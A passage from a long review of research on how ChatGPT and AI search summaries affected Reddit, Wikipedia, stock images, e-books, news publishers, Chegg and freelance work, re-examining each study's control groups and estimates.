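The 18.3% fall in the curiosity communities is the largest estimate in the paper and highly significant (p = 0.002). Without the placebo dates, a researcher would probably have blamed ChatGPT, which is very good at the questions people ask there. But these communities had been shrinking by about 18% a year for at least five years, and all 66 placebo estimates are negative. The launch made no detectable difference to the pace. Better search engines or Reddit's own ageing may explain the long decline.

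For advice communities, the placebo estimates average almost exactly zero, which is good evidence for parallel trends. But their standard deviation is 0.062 log points, compared with the standard error of 0.043 behind the published interval. If the larger figure is a better measure of the method's noise, the interval would exclude only falls of more than about 7%. This check is rough because the placebo windows overlap, so their estimates are not independent, but it suggests that the 3.4% limit is a little too precise. Gao and Hahn's 8.3% would still be slightly outside the wider interval.

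The results for support communities are less clear. These communities had been gaining about 11% a year on the hobby communities, and after the launch they lost 1.8%. That is more than 11% below their earlier trend, and the privacy explanation predicts a shortfall in these communities. However, the placebo estimates for this group range so widely that a shortfall of this size could easily have nothing to do with ChatGPT. Ibrahim and Zaki draw no conclusion from comparing support with advice communities. That comparison produced the false 13% fall just before the launch, described earlier.

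So the evidence against a fall is good for practical questions and much weaker for personal ones. Gao and Hahn's communities included both kinds. *Do Students Still Ask Each Other?* (Koonchanok, 2026) adds evidence against a fall in practical questions, from Reddit communities for the SAT, an American university admission test. Requests for explanations did not drop at the launch, and questions about how to plan preparation grew faster afterwards. The study had no control group.

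### Were the remaining posts human?

A steady number of posts could hide a loss of human writing if AI-written posts had filled the gap. Ibrahim and Zaki worked out how many it would take. At the lower end of their interval, advice communities had 96.6% of the posts they would otherwise have had. If machines wrote 5.1% of those, relative to hobby communities, human posts would stand at

$$0.966 \times (1 - 0.051) \approx 0.917$$

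which is Gao and Hahn's 8.3% fall.

They then scored 274,411 posts from 2021–22 and 2024–25 with Fast-DetectGPT, a program that measures how closely a text follows the words a language model would predict. Such detectors often misjudge single texts and are biased against people writing in a second language, so the researchers averaged the scores within each community instead of labelling individual posts as human or AI. They applied difference-in-differences to these averages to cancel out any error that stays constant over time.

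To turn scores into shares of posts, they asked four language models to write posts under the titles of 300 real ones from before the launch. Posts by OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 2.48 points higher than human posts. Between the two periods, the average score in advice communities rose by 0.053 points relative to hobby communities. Dividing 0.053 by 2.48 gives 2.1%. Posts by GLM-5.2, the hardest of the four models to detect, scored only 1.56 points higher than human posts, which gives 3.4%. The share of AI-written posts therefore seems to have grown by 2 to 3 percentage points more in advice communities than in hobby communities, which is less than the 5.1 needed.

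The margin is thin, though. Only the GPT-4o calibration has a confidence interval that excludes 5.1%. For the other three models, the upper end is between 5.4 and 6.5%. Restricting the sample to posts of at least 500 characters raised the estimates to between 3.5 and 5.6%. The detector cannot score posts shorter than 200 characters, which made up a quarter of posts in advice communities and more than half in hobby communities in 2024–25. The test also measures only the difference between two groups, so it would miss AI-written posts that spread equally through both.

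Comments are a bigger problem, because they contain the answers. Among AI-written comments, Fast-DetectGPT could reliably recognise only GPT-4o's. A second detector, Binoculars, also recognised those by Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model, and found no extra rise among 223,775 comments. Neither detector could reliably tell comments by DeepSeek-V3 or GLM-5.2 from human ones. People may have kept asking each other questions while chatbots wrote some of the replies, and these detectors might have missed it.

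### Reddit after Google began to summarise it

Because six months is a short time for a technology that people were still adopting, Ibrahim and Zaki also compared January 2021 to November 2022 with January 2024 to November 2025. Posting in advice communities was 24% higher in the later period relative to hobby communities. The only placebo run of that length showed a rise of about 10%, and subtracting it leaves 13%.

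They do not attribute the rise to ChatGPT, because Google changed how people find Reddit around the same time. In February 2024 Google signed a licensing deal with Reddit, and that May it gave all its US users AI Overviews, short AI-written answers at the top of the search results with links to their sources. The gap between advice and hobby communities was wide in early 2024, after the deal and before AI Overviews, and gradually fell back towards zero during 2025. A temporary boost from Google could produce that pattern, and so could a slow loss of questions to better chatbots that an earlier boost had hidden.

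For the observed rise to have masked an 8.3% fall, machines and search traffic together would have had to add about a third more posts than the communities would otherwise have received. The detector results suggest that machines wrote only a small part of those extra posts. The best evidence on search traffic comes from *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (Zhang, Cui and Zhang, 2026), which covers only AI Overviews. It uses a Google rule that bars AI Overviews from drawing on communities with adult content, though ordinary search results still list them. The paper compares 70,683 general communities, the treated group, with 34,329 adult communities, the control group.

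After AI Overviews reached six more countries on 15 August 2024, daily comments in general communities rose by 12.0% relative to adult communities, and the number of people commenting rose by 12.4%. There was no detectable change in new posts. People who follow a link from Google arrive at an existing thread, where they can comment but have less reason to start a new one.

Part of the 12% comes from a decline in the control group, the adult communities. Average daily comments there fell from 32 to 29, while those in general communities rose from 105 to 115. If something else was driving people away from the adult communities, the effect of AI Overviews would be nearer to 9%. But Zhang and colleagues compared changes in the number of comments, and comparing percentage changes would give about 22%, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

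The gain was 2.3 times as large in communities built on opinions and personal experience as in those built on facts. A short summary can answer a factual question, but it conveys only a little of what other people think. In August 2025, Google completed the worldwide release of AI Mode, which lets users ask follow-up questions within the search engine. Afterwards, the extra gain in comments for experience-based communities disappeared, and their extra gain in commenters shrank by 59%. AI answers therefore complemented Reddit discussion while they sent readers to it, but did so much less once people could continue the conversation on Google's own page.

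### Is the Stack Overflow result wrong too?

Ibrahim and Zaki show that Reddit communities drift apart by as much as 0.3 log points a year without any event, which is more than most published effects of ChatGPT. They say such drift could explain the estimates in some studies, including those of Stack Overflow. The warning is fair, but they did not re-estimate anything for Stack Overflow. They do rule out a fall of that size in Reddit's advice communities.

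They write that no earlier study used a control group that AI could not easily replace over the same months, but the four comparison sites in del Rio-Chanona and colleagues' study were such a group, though a small and imperfect one. The estimate from that comparison still includes the effects of anything that affected only Stack Overflow, such as its ban on AI-written answers, but that is a narrower weakness than having no such control.

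Burtch and colleagues used the previous year as their control, so a steady decline would appear in both winters and cancel out, leaving only a change in the rate of decline.

Stack Overflow declined as much in six months as it previously had in almost three years, while Reddit's curiosity communities kept shrinking at the same rate as before. An older trend can explain the decline in the curiosity communities, but it would have had to accelerate suddenly in the winter of 2022–23 to explain the one on Stack Overflow.

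The platforms probably do differ. The subject of the questions can't fully explain the difference, because Reddit's communities for learning Python and programming are in the advice group that did not fall. Social ties are a plausible reason, and a finding from Stack Exchange, the network that includes Stack Overflow, fits it. Quinn and Gutt (2025), in *Heterogeneous Effects of Generative artificial intelligence (GenAI) on Knowledge Seeking*, found that the fall in questions there came mainly from casual users, who asked about 18.2% fewer. But none of these studies measured friendship or belonging on either platform, and people asking strangers about a tax form or a car repair may not be there for company.

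Ibrahim and Zaki suggest other differences. People who have been in the same position can offer their judgement on a public question, and the answers stay online for others to find. Stack Overflow also enforces stricter posting rules, so a user with a borderline question may prefer to ask a chatbot. AI may even help some people write better questions for Reddit. Ibrahim and Zaki cannot separate these explanations with their data.

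### Wikipedia's readers and editors

When someone asks ChatGPT instead of Stack Overflow, Stack Overflow gets one fewer question. But most Wikipedia readers never edit the site, so a chatbot could take away many of them without immediately reducing the number of edits.

Reeves, Yin and Simperl (2024), in *Exploring the Impact of ChatGPT on Wikipedia Engagement*, followed twelve language editions of Wikipedia from January 2021 to the start of 2024. Speakers of six of the languages, including English, Arabic and Italian, could generally use ChatGPT. The other six, including Russian, Farsi and Vietnamese, are spoken mainly in countries where it was banned or unavailable for most of its first year. After adjusting for each edition's seasonal pattern and long-term trend, they found that page views rose after the launch in five of the six editions in each group, including a 7.5% rise in English.

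Wikipedia views rose by an average of about 8% in the six language editions where ChatGPT was available and 15% in the six where it was not. Reeves and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT may have limited growth where it was available. But the changes varied much more within each group, from −8.5% in Swahili to +18.3% in Arabic with access, and from −5.6% in Russian to +30.3% in Farsi without it. With only six languages on each side, the 7-point gap could easily be chance. The researchers also could not account for elections, protests and other national events that send people to Wikipedia.

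An average over all of Wikipedia may also hide losses on the pages that ChatGPT can best replace. To find these pages, Lyu, Siderius and colleagues (2025), in *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT*, asked GPT-3.5 to write an encyclopedia article from the title of each of 2,206 popular English articles created since January 2020. The half that most resembled GPT-3.5's versions became the treated group, and the other half became the control group.

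After the launch, articles that resembled ChatGPT's version got about 29,000 fewer views a month in their first six months, relative to the others. But in the underlying data, views of the similar articles hardly changed, while views of the dissimilar ones rose. GPT-3.5 was trained on text up to September 2021, so the dissimilar articles probably include many on people and events that became news later. News coverage may have increased their views, which would make ChatGPT's effect look larger than it was.

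There is less evidence of a decline in Wikipedia editing. Reeves and colleagues found no significant change in the number of edits or editors in the English, Italian and Swedish editions. Lyu and colleagues estimated about 7 fewer edits a month on new articles similar to ChatGPT's output, but the result was significant only at the 10% level and faded for articles more than ten months old. Editors may respond more slowly than readers because they write partly for an audience.

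### Fewer visits from Google

A larger change in how people reach Wikipedia came with Google's AI Overviews, a year and a half after ChatGPT. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) compared English Wikipedia articles with the same articles in other languages, because Google launched the summaries in the United States first.

Their estimate has fallen by two thirds between versions. In April 2026 they reported that English articles had lost about 15% of their daily views, using Hindi, Indonesian, Japanese and Portuguese articles as controls. The average English article in that sample went from 1,458 views a day to 1,216, a loss of 242, while the average control article went from 153 to 133, a loss of about 21. The difference between those losses is 221 views, or 15% of the English article's original views. But the English articles lost 17% of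 their views and the controls lost 14%, so in proportional terms the English articles did less than 4% worse.

A later revision compares proportions, counts only visits from search engines and uses German and French articles as controls. The loss is 5.45% relative to German and 4.82% relative to French, and a placebo launch in March 2024 shows no significant fall. With Japanese articles and a shorter period, the loss is 16.5%, so the choice of language still matters. The two European comparisons agree and cover a longer period, so about 5% is the better estimate. It averages over all searchers, including many who never saw a summary, so the loss among people who did see one is probably larger.

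A 5% drop across the articles studied is about 100 million fewer visits a month. English Wikipedia gets roughly 7.5 billion views in an average month, based on Pew Research Center figures, so the direct loss is a little over 1% of its traffic. The true loss could be larger, because the sample leaves out many pages and visitors from Google often click through to other articles.

Total readership has fallen by more than that. In October 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported that human page views over the previous few months were about 8% lower than a year earlier. The foundation's Marshall Miller blamed generative AI and social media (quoted in FlowingData, 2025). No control group supports that explanation, and the fall became visible only after a burst of suspicious traffic from Brazil led the foundation to change how it separates people from bots. Bots viewed Wikipedia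 pages more than 88 billion times in 2025, according to Pew Research Center, which is nearly half of a typical year's human views, so a small error in sorting bots from people could shift the human count by several per cent.

*Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs* (2025) also describes slightly lower views of some scientific categories in the second half of 2024, and falls in the German, French and especially Spanish editions, without establishing a link to AI. Elena Simperl, one of the researchers behind the twelve-language study, said in King's College London's *Fears of Wikipedia's end overblown, but challenges remain warn researchers* (2025) that AI companies' programs copy so many pages for training that Wikipedia's servers struggle to keep up. The two studies of editing use data that stop by the start of 2024, before Google released AI Overviews to all its American users, so they cannot show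 whether editors have since left as some readers did.

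## What happened to paid content: images, books, news and study help?

Volunteers write the content on Stack Overflow, Reddit and Wikipedia, so studies of those sites count posts, edits and visits. Image agencies, booksellers, newspapers and homework services sell what people make, so the makers' income matters too. Several of these businesses also accept AI-made work, which Stack Overflow banned, so their total output can grow while the amount made by people shrinks.

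Most of the evidence on images and books comes from events other than ChatGPT's launch, because the first version could not generate images and wrote book-length text poorly.

### Stock images: more pictures, fewer human artists

*Generative AI in Equilibrium* (Goldberg and Lam, 2025) studies one of the largest stock-image sites, which license ready-made photographs and illustrations to journalists, bloggers and advertisers. In December 2022 the site announced that artists could sell AI-generated images, and the policy took effect six months later. The study examines this policy rather than the launch of ChatGPT, which came within weeks of the announcement. Artists must label AI images and lose their accounts if they lie, so the researchers could count human and AI work separately.

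For legal reasons, the site did not allow AI images of real brands. Goldberg and Lam collected images under 1,841 search terms. The 395 terms that were brands, such as Starbucks or Chanel, are the control group, and terms such as "tennis ball" are the treated group.

The newest estimates come from *Generative AI & Creative Goods* (Goldberg, 2026). Relative to the brand terms, the number of new images rose by 136% and the number of active artists by 47%. The number of images made without AI fell by 15%, and the number of artists making them fell by 29%. Total sales rose by 82%, while sales of non-AI images fell by 28%. AI images therefore substituted for human ones on this site, and the gains went to buyers and to artists who used AI. Part of the 29% drop may be artists who switched to AI and stayed on the site.

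The decline in human-made images began before AI images went on sale. In the six months after the announcement, non-AI images fell by 14% and the number of artists making them fell by 16%, according to the 2025 draft. Goldberg and Lam attribute this to artists leaving in response to the news. Another possible explanation is that buyers could already make their own pictures with Midjourney or DALL-E 2, which could replace a photograph of a tennis ball more easily than one of a Starbucks shop. Goldberg and Lam think this is less likely, because buyers go to such a site for images with clear copyright. The estimated loss may also be too small, because artists who give up on the site stop uploading brand pictures too.

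Non-AI images fell by 17% in markets made up mostly of pictures of people, compared with 23% elsewhere. The site requires a signed release from anyone recognisable in an image, which is awkward to obtain when an AI picture happens to resemble somebody.

Adobe Stock, another large agency, had 8.5 million AI images in May 2023, or 2.5% of its collection, according to PetaPixel's *Almost Half of the Images on Adobe Stock Are AI-Generated* (2025). By April 2025 it had 313 million, alongside 342 million other images. If 8.5 million was 2.5%, there were about 331 million other images in 2023. Their number therefore grew by only some 10 million in two years, while the number of AI images grew by more than 300 million. The 10 million is very approximate because of rounding, and Adobe may have deleted old files.

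### Why output can rise while each artist earns less

The stock image site that Goldberg and Lam studied charges the same for every image and pays the artist 33% of the net price, or about $1 per licence on a $30 plan for 10 images. AI did not change this fee, so an artist's income from the site depends on how many licences they sell.

Before the policy, about 24% of new images outside the brand markets sold, so an artist who uploaded 100 images sold 24. Goldberg's percentages imply that afterward the average artist still working without AI uploaded roughly 20% more images (0.85 / 0.71), and each image was roughly 15% less likely to sell (0.72 / 0.85). An artist who went from 100 uploads to 120 would therefore still sell about 24, while one who stayed at 100 would sell about 20 and lose about 15% of the income from new work. Average uploads may also have risen simply because artists who uploaded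 little left first, without anyone uploading more.

When artists who use AI are included, uploads per artist rose by 61% and sales per artist by 24%. The 2025 draft instead implies that sales per artist fell by about 22%. In both versions, non-AI sales fell and a given image became less likely to sell. Neither version measures earnings, and both count only sales of newly uploaded images, so they miss any loss on an artist's older work.

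When prices can fall, cheaper production may attract enough new orders to raise income. *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium* (2023) studies a Chinese platform where clients commission pictures. The unexpected leak of an image-generating model cut production costs much more for anime-style pictures than for other genres, which serve as the control group. The paper reports that average prices fell by 64%, orders rose by 121% and revenue rose by 56%.

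Those three figures fit together as log points, since −0.64 plus 1.21 is 0.57, close to the reported 0.56. They don't fit as percentages, because a price at 36% of its old level and orders at 221% would leave revenue 20% lower. On the log-point reading, prices fell by 47%, orders rose by 235% and revenue rose by 75%. The implied elasticity of demand is about 1.9 (1.21 / 0.64), well above 1, the level at which spending stays constant.

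Artists already on the platform kept most of the market and gained the most. Orders rose to 3.35 times their old level, so artists' total hours rose only if a picture still took more than about 30% of the time it used to take. AI raised human artists' revenue on this platform but reduced their sales on the stock site. An artist working on commission can use AI to serve a particular client, whereas a stock photographer competes with everyone else's AI images for the same search results.

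### Illustrators who don't use AI

*Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators* studies Pixiv, a site where illustrators and comic artists post their work. Most studies cannot separate creators who use AI from those who compete with it, but this one tracks the majority of established creators, who did not take up AI as a main tool. After a well-known image generator launched, the illustrators in this group posted significantly less. Comic artists were less affected, because a comic needs the same characters in the same style from panel to panel, which image generators could not easily produce.

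Illustrators' posts also received fewer bookmarks, which indicate readers' interest. Illustrators who drew characters popular with AI users, such as Pokémon, cut their uploads the most. Kim and Jin, two of the researchers, also report that illustrators highly exposed to AI avoided the tags common on AI images and drew from more fictional worlds. Uploads and bookmarks don't measure income, but a creator with fewer viewers has less chance of making a sale.

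Some illustrators may leave a site because they object to AI. In *Generative AI, Platform Stances, and Content Creator Behavior*, Huang, Fu and Ghose (2026) studied policy decisions by two Chinese art sites. Creators became less active on Lofter after it launched its own image generator, and more active on Graffiti Kingdom after it banned AI art. Fu's (2026) summary, under the same title, adds that the increase on Graffiti Kingdom held at least in the short term. A ban both removes competing pictures and signals support for artists, so we can't tell from these two events how much of the response was due to lost viewers.

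In a study of music videos described by Carnegie Mellon University, AI widened the gap in performance and output between low-ability and high-ability creators who used it. In much of the earlier research, by contrast, AI helped weaker workers most.

### Books: three times as many, with roughly the same readers

Amazon lets anyone publish an e-book without a publisher. According to NBER's *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market*, the number of new e-books there grew from about 120,000 a month in late 2022, when ChatGPT launched, to about 300,000 a month in late 2025. Releases were already rising before ChatGPT, from 80,000–100,000 a month in 2020 and early 2021, and they reached only 140,000–150,000 a month in 2023. Most of the increase came in 2024 and 2025, when models had become much better at long texts.

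Reimers and Waldfogel (2026), in *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, therefore use differences between book categories as well as the launch date. In a sample of more than 333,000 e-books released from 2020 to 2025, they compared categories where the number of new titles grew quickly with categories where it grew slowly, assuming that AI caused the difference. This is weaker than using a control group chosen beforehand, because a category can also grow quickly when it becomes fashionable. Traditional publishing had no comparable surge. The number of new ISBNs, the identifiers that publishers register, fell from 2.74 million in 2023 to 2.37 million in 2024.

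The researchers measured a book's quality by how many readers rated it, adjusted for how long it had been on sale. Average quality fell, but in each category the best 100 releases of the month were about as good as before, and the next thousand or so were better. Suppose that 1,000 books came out each month and 2,000 do now. With the same mix of good and bad books, the 500th-best would move from the middle of the list to the top quarter, so it would be better than the old 500th-best. If the added books are worse on average, the mean falls, but the 500th-best book can still improve.

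The average number of ratings per book can fall, however, without books getting worse. If three times as many books appear and people read the same number a year as before, each book gets fewer readers on average, even if the new ones are as good as the old. A lost sale costs an author who lives on sales the same income whether the cause is crowding or bad writing.

In a revised version of the paper, Reimers and Waldfogel used software to detect AI text. They find that more than half of the e-books released in 2025 contain some, and that these books have fewer readers and account for the decline in the average. Most of the gap exists because the authors who use AI would have attracted few readers without it. In the January version, they had already found that authors who started publishing after language models arrived mostly produced low-quality work, while earlier authors published faster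 and produced more of their better work.

Readers also gained. The January version estimated that consumer surplus, the value readers get beyond what they pay, would eventually rise by a quarter to a half. The revision estimates that AI books raised it by 7% in 2025. The 7% figure is the safer guide to what has happened so far because it is based on books identified as containing AI, whereas the earlier figure is a long-run projection. Neither version reports authors' earnings.

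### News: fewer visits, but no collapse in hiring

In *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI*, Zhao and Berman (2025) examined whether 30 large news publishers, including CNN, *The New York Times* and the *Daily Mail*, used ChatGPT to publish more articles with fewer journalists.

Visits to news sites fell modestly from mid-January 2023, about six weeks after ChatGPT's launch. At first only direct visits fell. Visits from search engines held steady until Google introduced AI Overviews in May 2024, after which both fell. The timing of the first fall is consistent with an effect of ChatGPT, but there is no control group, and the statistical method that found this break also found four others in 2022. One of those was a rise in September, so the January fall may partly reflect the end of a busy autumn for news that included the American midterm elections.

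The number of articles on news sites did not grow. Zhao and Berman used the top 100 retail websites as a control group and found that the code marking articles and sections on news pages fell by 31% after November 2022, though this drop is only marginally significant. Buttons, forms and other interactive elements rose by 68%, and advertising components by 50%. The publishers added features that a chatbot could not easily reproduce and tried to earn more from each visit.

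For hiring, the treated group is editorial jobs, such as writers and editors, and the control group is all other jobs at the same publishers. After the launch, editorial postings rose by 7.6 a month per publisher relative to the others (95% interval 2.9 to 12.3). Postings of both kinds were falling and editorial ones fell more slowly, so the relative rise doesn't mean that newsrooms expanded. Counting postings instead of percentages also favours the smaller group, since an equal proportional fall removes more postings from the larger one. However, the editorial share of postings did not fall, so there is no sign that publishers singled out journalists. Job postings are weak evidence about redundancies among existing staff and don't cover freelance reporters.

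About 75% of the publishers blocked AI companies' crawlers, the programs that copy web pages, mostly from mid-2023. Over the next six weeks, their traffic fell by about 7% compared with publishers that had not yet blocked the crawlers or never did. Zhao and Berman suggest that chatbots then mentioned these newspapers less often. That would be a quick effect, since blocking crawlers in 2023 could not remove articles from the older text that GPT-3.5 had learned from. The estimate is also no longer statistically significant after about 20 weeks, and its interval includes zero among the human visitors in a browsing panel.

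Some publishers have kept growing. *The New York Times* added 420,000 digital subscribers in the third quarter of 2026 (Katz, 2026, *New York Times Faces AI Questions as Digital Subscriber Growth Shines*). But it is one of the best-known newspapers in the world, so its growth is a poor guide to how other newspapers are doing.

### Chegg: a company whose product ChatGPT gave away

Chegg sells students homework help, including answers from more than 150,000 experts. In the first quarter of 2023 it had 5.1 million subscribers, 5% fewer than a year earlier. On 1 May its chief executive, Dan Rosensweig, told investors that ChatGPT had not noticeably affected new accounts early in the year, but that student interest in it had jumped since March and was now slowing new sign-ups (Fierce Network, *Chegg Announces 1Q Results, Impact of ChatGPT on Future Business*). Chegg withdrew its forecast for the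 year, Fortune (2023) reported.

Existing subscribers mostly stayed, so the loss was gradual. A student who pays for Chegg may keep it until graduation, while next year's students never sign up. By the second quarter of 2025, Chegg had 2.6 million subscribers, about half as many as in early 2023. Revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $46.5 million, 40% less than a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Chegg Projects Fourth-Quarter Revenue of $38 Million to $40 Million* (2026).

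Chegg's job-skills and language courses offer a rough control group for its study-help business. Chegg (2026) reported that total revenue fell 39% in 2025, to $376.9 million, while revenue from the courses fell 7%, to $68.7 million. The rest, which is study help, therefore fell by about 43%. If the company's management or brand had failed generally, revenue from the courses should have fallen by more than 7%, although AI can teach languages too.

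ChatGPT is a plausible cause of Chegg's first losses, but they date from March 2023, when GPT-4 came out, rather than from ChatGPT's launch. Management blames later losses on Google's AI Overviews as well as chatbots, because students who get an answer on the search page don't visit Chegg's site, according to Quartr's *Chegg (CHGG) Q1 2025 earnings summary*. Students can now get far more homework answers than before 2022, most of them from machines, while Chegg, which paid people to write answers, has lost half its customers.

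### Which results date from the ChatGPT launch

Of the studies with a comparison group below, only the one on news hiring uses 30 November 2022 as its event.

| Market | Event | Comparison group | Total output | Established or non-AI producers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock images (Goldberg) | Site's AI policy, announced December 2022 | Brand search terms | New images +136% | Non-AI images −15%, artists making them −29% |
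| Commissioned anime art (*The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium*) | Leak of an image generator | Other genres | Orders up about 235%, read as log points | Established artists gained most |
| Pixiv (*Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators*) | Launch of an image generator | Comic artists | Not reported here | Illustrators posted less |
| E-books (Reimers and Waldfogel) | Spread of language models, 2022–25 | Slower-growing categories | New titles nearly tripled | Earlier authors published faster |
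| News hiring (Zhao and Berman) | ChatGPT launch | Other jobs at the same publishers | No rise in articles | Editorial postings fell more slowly than others |
| Study help (Chegg) | Student interest from March 2023 | None | Not measured | Subscribers down by half by mid-2025 |

*The Labor Market Effect of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Artists* compares American art occupations with high and low AI exposure scores from 2017 to 2024, before and after ChatGPT's launch. It finds little sign that earnings fell in the more exposed occupations through 2023, and mixed evidence on employment. But the scores rate how much of a job a language model could do. An illustrator may have a low score and still lose commissions to an image generator like Midjourney, so the comparison group may include some of the artists whom AI hurt most.

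## How much freelance work did ChatGPT take away?

On freelance platforms such as Upwork and Fiverr, a client posts a job, freelancers offer to do it for a price, and the client chooses one of them. Many of the jobs are small writing, translation or programming tasks, which people also began giving to ChatGPT in December 2022. Four research teams have used platform records to measure how much of this work disappeared after the launch. A researcher at a payments company has looked at what client firms spent money on instead.

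Platforms show the effects of a new tool early because the contracts are short. Teutloff, Einsiedler and colleagues (2025), in *Winners and losers of generative AI*, analysed more than 3 million job posts, about half of them for projects of up to three weeks. A client who orders a blog post every Monday decides every Monday whether to hire somebody, and can switch to ChatGPT the following week without dismissing anyone. A company with a staff writer has a contract to end, and it usually needs the writer for meetings, emails and clients as well. A chatbot that can do only part of such a job may therefore leave no mark on employment statistics at first, as the researchers behind the Upwork study point out in Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?*

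Freelance jobs also have a defined result, so someone who wants a text copyedited can paste it into ChatGPT and judge the answer immediately. The platforms record each post's date, requested skills, budget and number of bids. Researchers can therefore count the demand for a narrow kind of work week by week, without relying on a single exposure score for a whole occupation.

The same features make freelance platforms unrepresentative of the rest of the economy. Jobs on them are among the easiest to hand to a chatbot, so losses are probably larger there than among employees.

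### Writers and designers on Upwork

Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024) collected the public profiles of about 80,000 Upwork freelancers in April 2023 for *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*. Each profile lists past jobs and pay, so they could reconstruct every person's monthly work back to January 2022. The treated group offered writing, proofreading or copyediting. The control group worked in occupations that ChatGPT affected less, such as administrative support and video editing.

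After the launch, writers' monthly jobs fell by 2% and their monthly earnings by 5.2% relative to the control group. Hui and colleagues repeated the analysis for designers and artists after the release of the image generators DALL-E 2 and Midjourney, and found losses of 2.1% of jobs and 5.2% of earnings. A seasonal pattern is unlikely to have reduced work in two trades by nearly the same amount at different times of year. The estimate for designers may be too small, because it counts every month after April 2022 as affected, even though DALL-E 2 still had a waiting list that spring.

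The 2% figure understates the loss because of how it was calculated. The average freelancer in the data started a job only once every two or three months, so most people had no new job in most months. Zero has no logarithm, so Hui and colleagues used a similar function, the inverse hyperbolic sine, which equals zero when the number of jobs is zero. A change in this function is close to a percentage change for large numbers, but not for people who move between no jobs and one job. People who had no new jobs before or after ChatGPT's launch also pull the average change towards zero.

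Their other results give a better idea of the size. The chance that a writer started any job in a given month fell by 1.2 percentage points, which they describe as a drop of about 10%. So only about 12% of writers had been starting a job in a typical month. Those who still found work got about 4.7% fewer jobs each. Together, these figures imply that the number of jobs, as a share of its old level, came to

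$$0.90 \times 0.953 \approx 0.86$$

which is a loss of about 14%. Averaged over everybody, including the 88% with no new job, the same losses come to roughly the published 0.02. The calculation is rough, but it puts the Upwork result much closer to those of the other teams.

The estimated 5.2% fall in earnings has the same weakness. It also changes if pay is measured in cents instead of dollars, because with this function a move from nothing to 20,000 cents counts for more than a move from nothing to 200 dollars. Among writers who did find work, monthly pay fell by 5.1%, but that estimate is too noisy to rule out no change.

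The sample may also understate the losses, because Hui and colleagues saw only profiles that were still active in April 2023. If the worst-hit writers had already closed their accounts, their losses are missing. It is also unclear from the data whether clients offered less work or writers accepted less. Some writers may have found work outside Upwork, although Hui and colleagues cite earlier evidence that few freelancers use several platforms and that online and offline hiring don't replace each other much.

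### Counting the jobs that clients post

Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2025), in *Who is AI replacing?*, avoided the problem of missing freelancers by counting clients' job posts. Their data cover about 1.39 million posts from July 2021 to July 2023 on a large, unnamed platform. Clients label each post with the skills they need, and an algorithm grouped skills that often appear together into types of job. The researchers compared three "automation-prone" types (writing, engineering, and software, app and web development) with three "manual-intensive" ones (data entry, audio services and video services).

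Over the eight months after ChatGPT's launch, posts for automation-prone jobs fell by 21% relative to manual-intensive ones. The fall was 30% for writing, 21% for software and 10% for engineering, though the engineering estimate isn't statistically significant. Two newer methods that rely less on the assumption of parallel trends give smaller falls of about 16% overall and 21 to 24% for writing.

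The choice of control group matters a good deal here. Demirci and colleagues also report the average logarithm of weekly posts for each type of job before and after the launch. Writing fell by 0.49, data entry by 0.24, and audio and video services by only 0.07 each. The three control types fell by 0.13 on average, and subtracting that from 0.49 gives 0.36, the published estimate for writing. The same subtraction with part of the control group gives quite different answers:

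| Type of job | All three control types, as published | Data entry only | Audio and video only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | −30% | −22% | −34% |
| Software, app and web development | −21% | −11% | −25% |
| Engineering | −10% | none | −16% |

Data entry is a doubtful control, because people can ask ChatGPT for a spreadsheet formula that does some of the work. If the launch reduced demand for data entry, the right-hand column is closer to the truth. But demand for video editing may have been growing for unrelated reasons, which would exaggerate the losses in that column. Writing falls by more than a fifth with either control, but the losses in programming are much less certain.

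Google searches provide some further evidence that ChatGPT was responsible. Demirci and colleagues measured how often people searched for "ChatGPT" together with the name of each type of job. These searches rose steeply for writing and programming but were rare for the manual-intensive jobs. An increase of one standard deviation in the search index was associated with 8% fewer posts. But with so few types of job, almost any feature that separates writing from video editing would show a similar pattern.

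The comparison for image work starts on 20 July 2022, because the image generators reached the public between July and September. Over the following year, posts for graphic design and 3D modelling fell by 17% relative to the manual-intensive jobs. This decline had already reached about 13% before ChatGPT appeared, so ChatGPT can't have caused most of it.

### Posts, bids and money

In Demirci and colleagues' data, as few as a quarter of job posts ended with a client awarding the work to someone. If clients had only stopped posting jobs they would never have filled, freelancers would have lost little.

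Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *"Generate" the Future of Work through AI*, could check this because they had bids and payments as well as posts. Their data cover 1.6 million jobs from September 2021 to August 2023. The platform may be the same, since both teams counted about 2,700 skill labels. They grouped the jobs by skill requirements into 1,082 submarkets and matched each skill to the most similar of 774 occupations that have an exposure score for language models. Submarkets above a cut-off score formed the treated group. Most work on the platform produces text or code, so this group contains 917 submarkets, or 85%.

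The table below shows how the treated submarkets changed relative to the others over the nine months after the launch, according to the latest version of the paper. Liu and colleagues read their coefficients directly as percentages, which overstates the falls, so the last column converts the coefficients to percentage changes.

| Outcome | Coefficient (log points) | Percentage change |
|---|---|---|
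| Job posts | −0.221 | −20% |
| Bids | −0.168 | −15% |
| Value of completed jobs | −0.315 | −27% |
| Bids per job | +0.138 | +15% |

The value of completed jobs fell at least as much as the number of posts, so the lost posts included jobs that would have been completed. However, the estimated fall in value is much less precise, with a 95% confidence interval of about 13% to 39%. Liu and colleagues estimate the platform's loss at $10.3 million a year, but the same calculation with the converted percentage gives about $8.3 million.

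Freelancers who stayed also faced more competition, because bids fell less than job posts did. Demirci and colleagues likewise found that, among clients who posted both before and after the launch, bids per post rose by 8.6% more in the automation-prone jobs.

The two teams disagree about images. Liu and colleagues found no significant change in posts, bids or payments for image-related work after the release of either the image generators or ChatGPT. If both teams studied the same platform, the difference must come from how they grouped the jobs and which control they used. The evidence that image tools took work from freelance designers is therefore weaker than the evidence on ChatGPT and writing.

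### Writing and translation in finer detail

The data that Teutloff and colleagues used come from a platform based in the United States. They let a language model group posts with similar skill requirements, which produced 116 skill clusters, some as narrow as writing "About us" pages for websites. They then sorted the clusters by what the first ChatGPT could do for the work:

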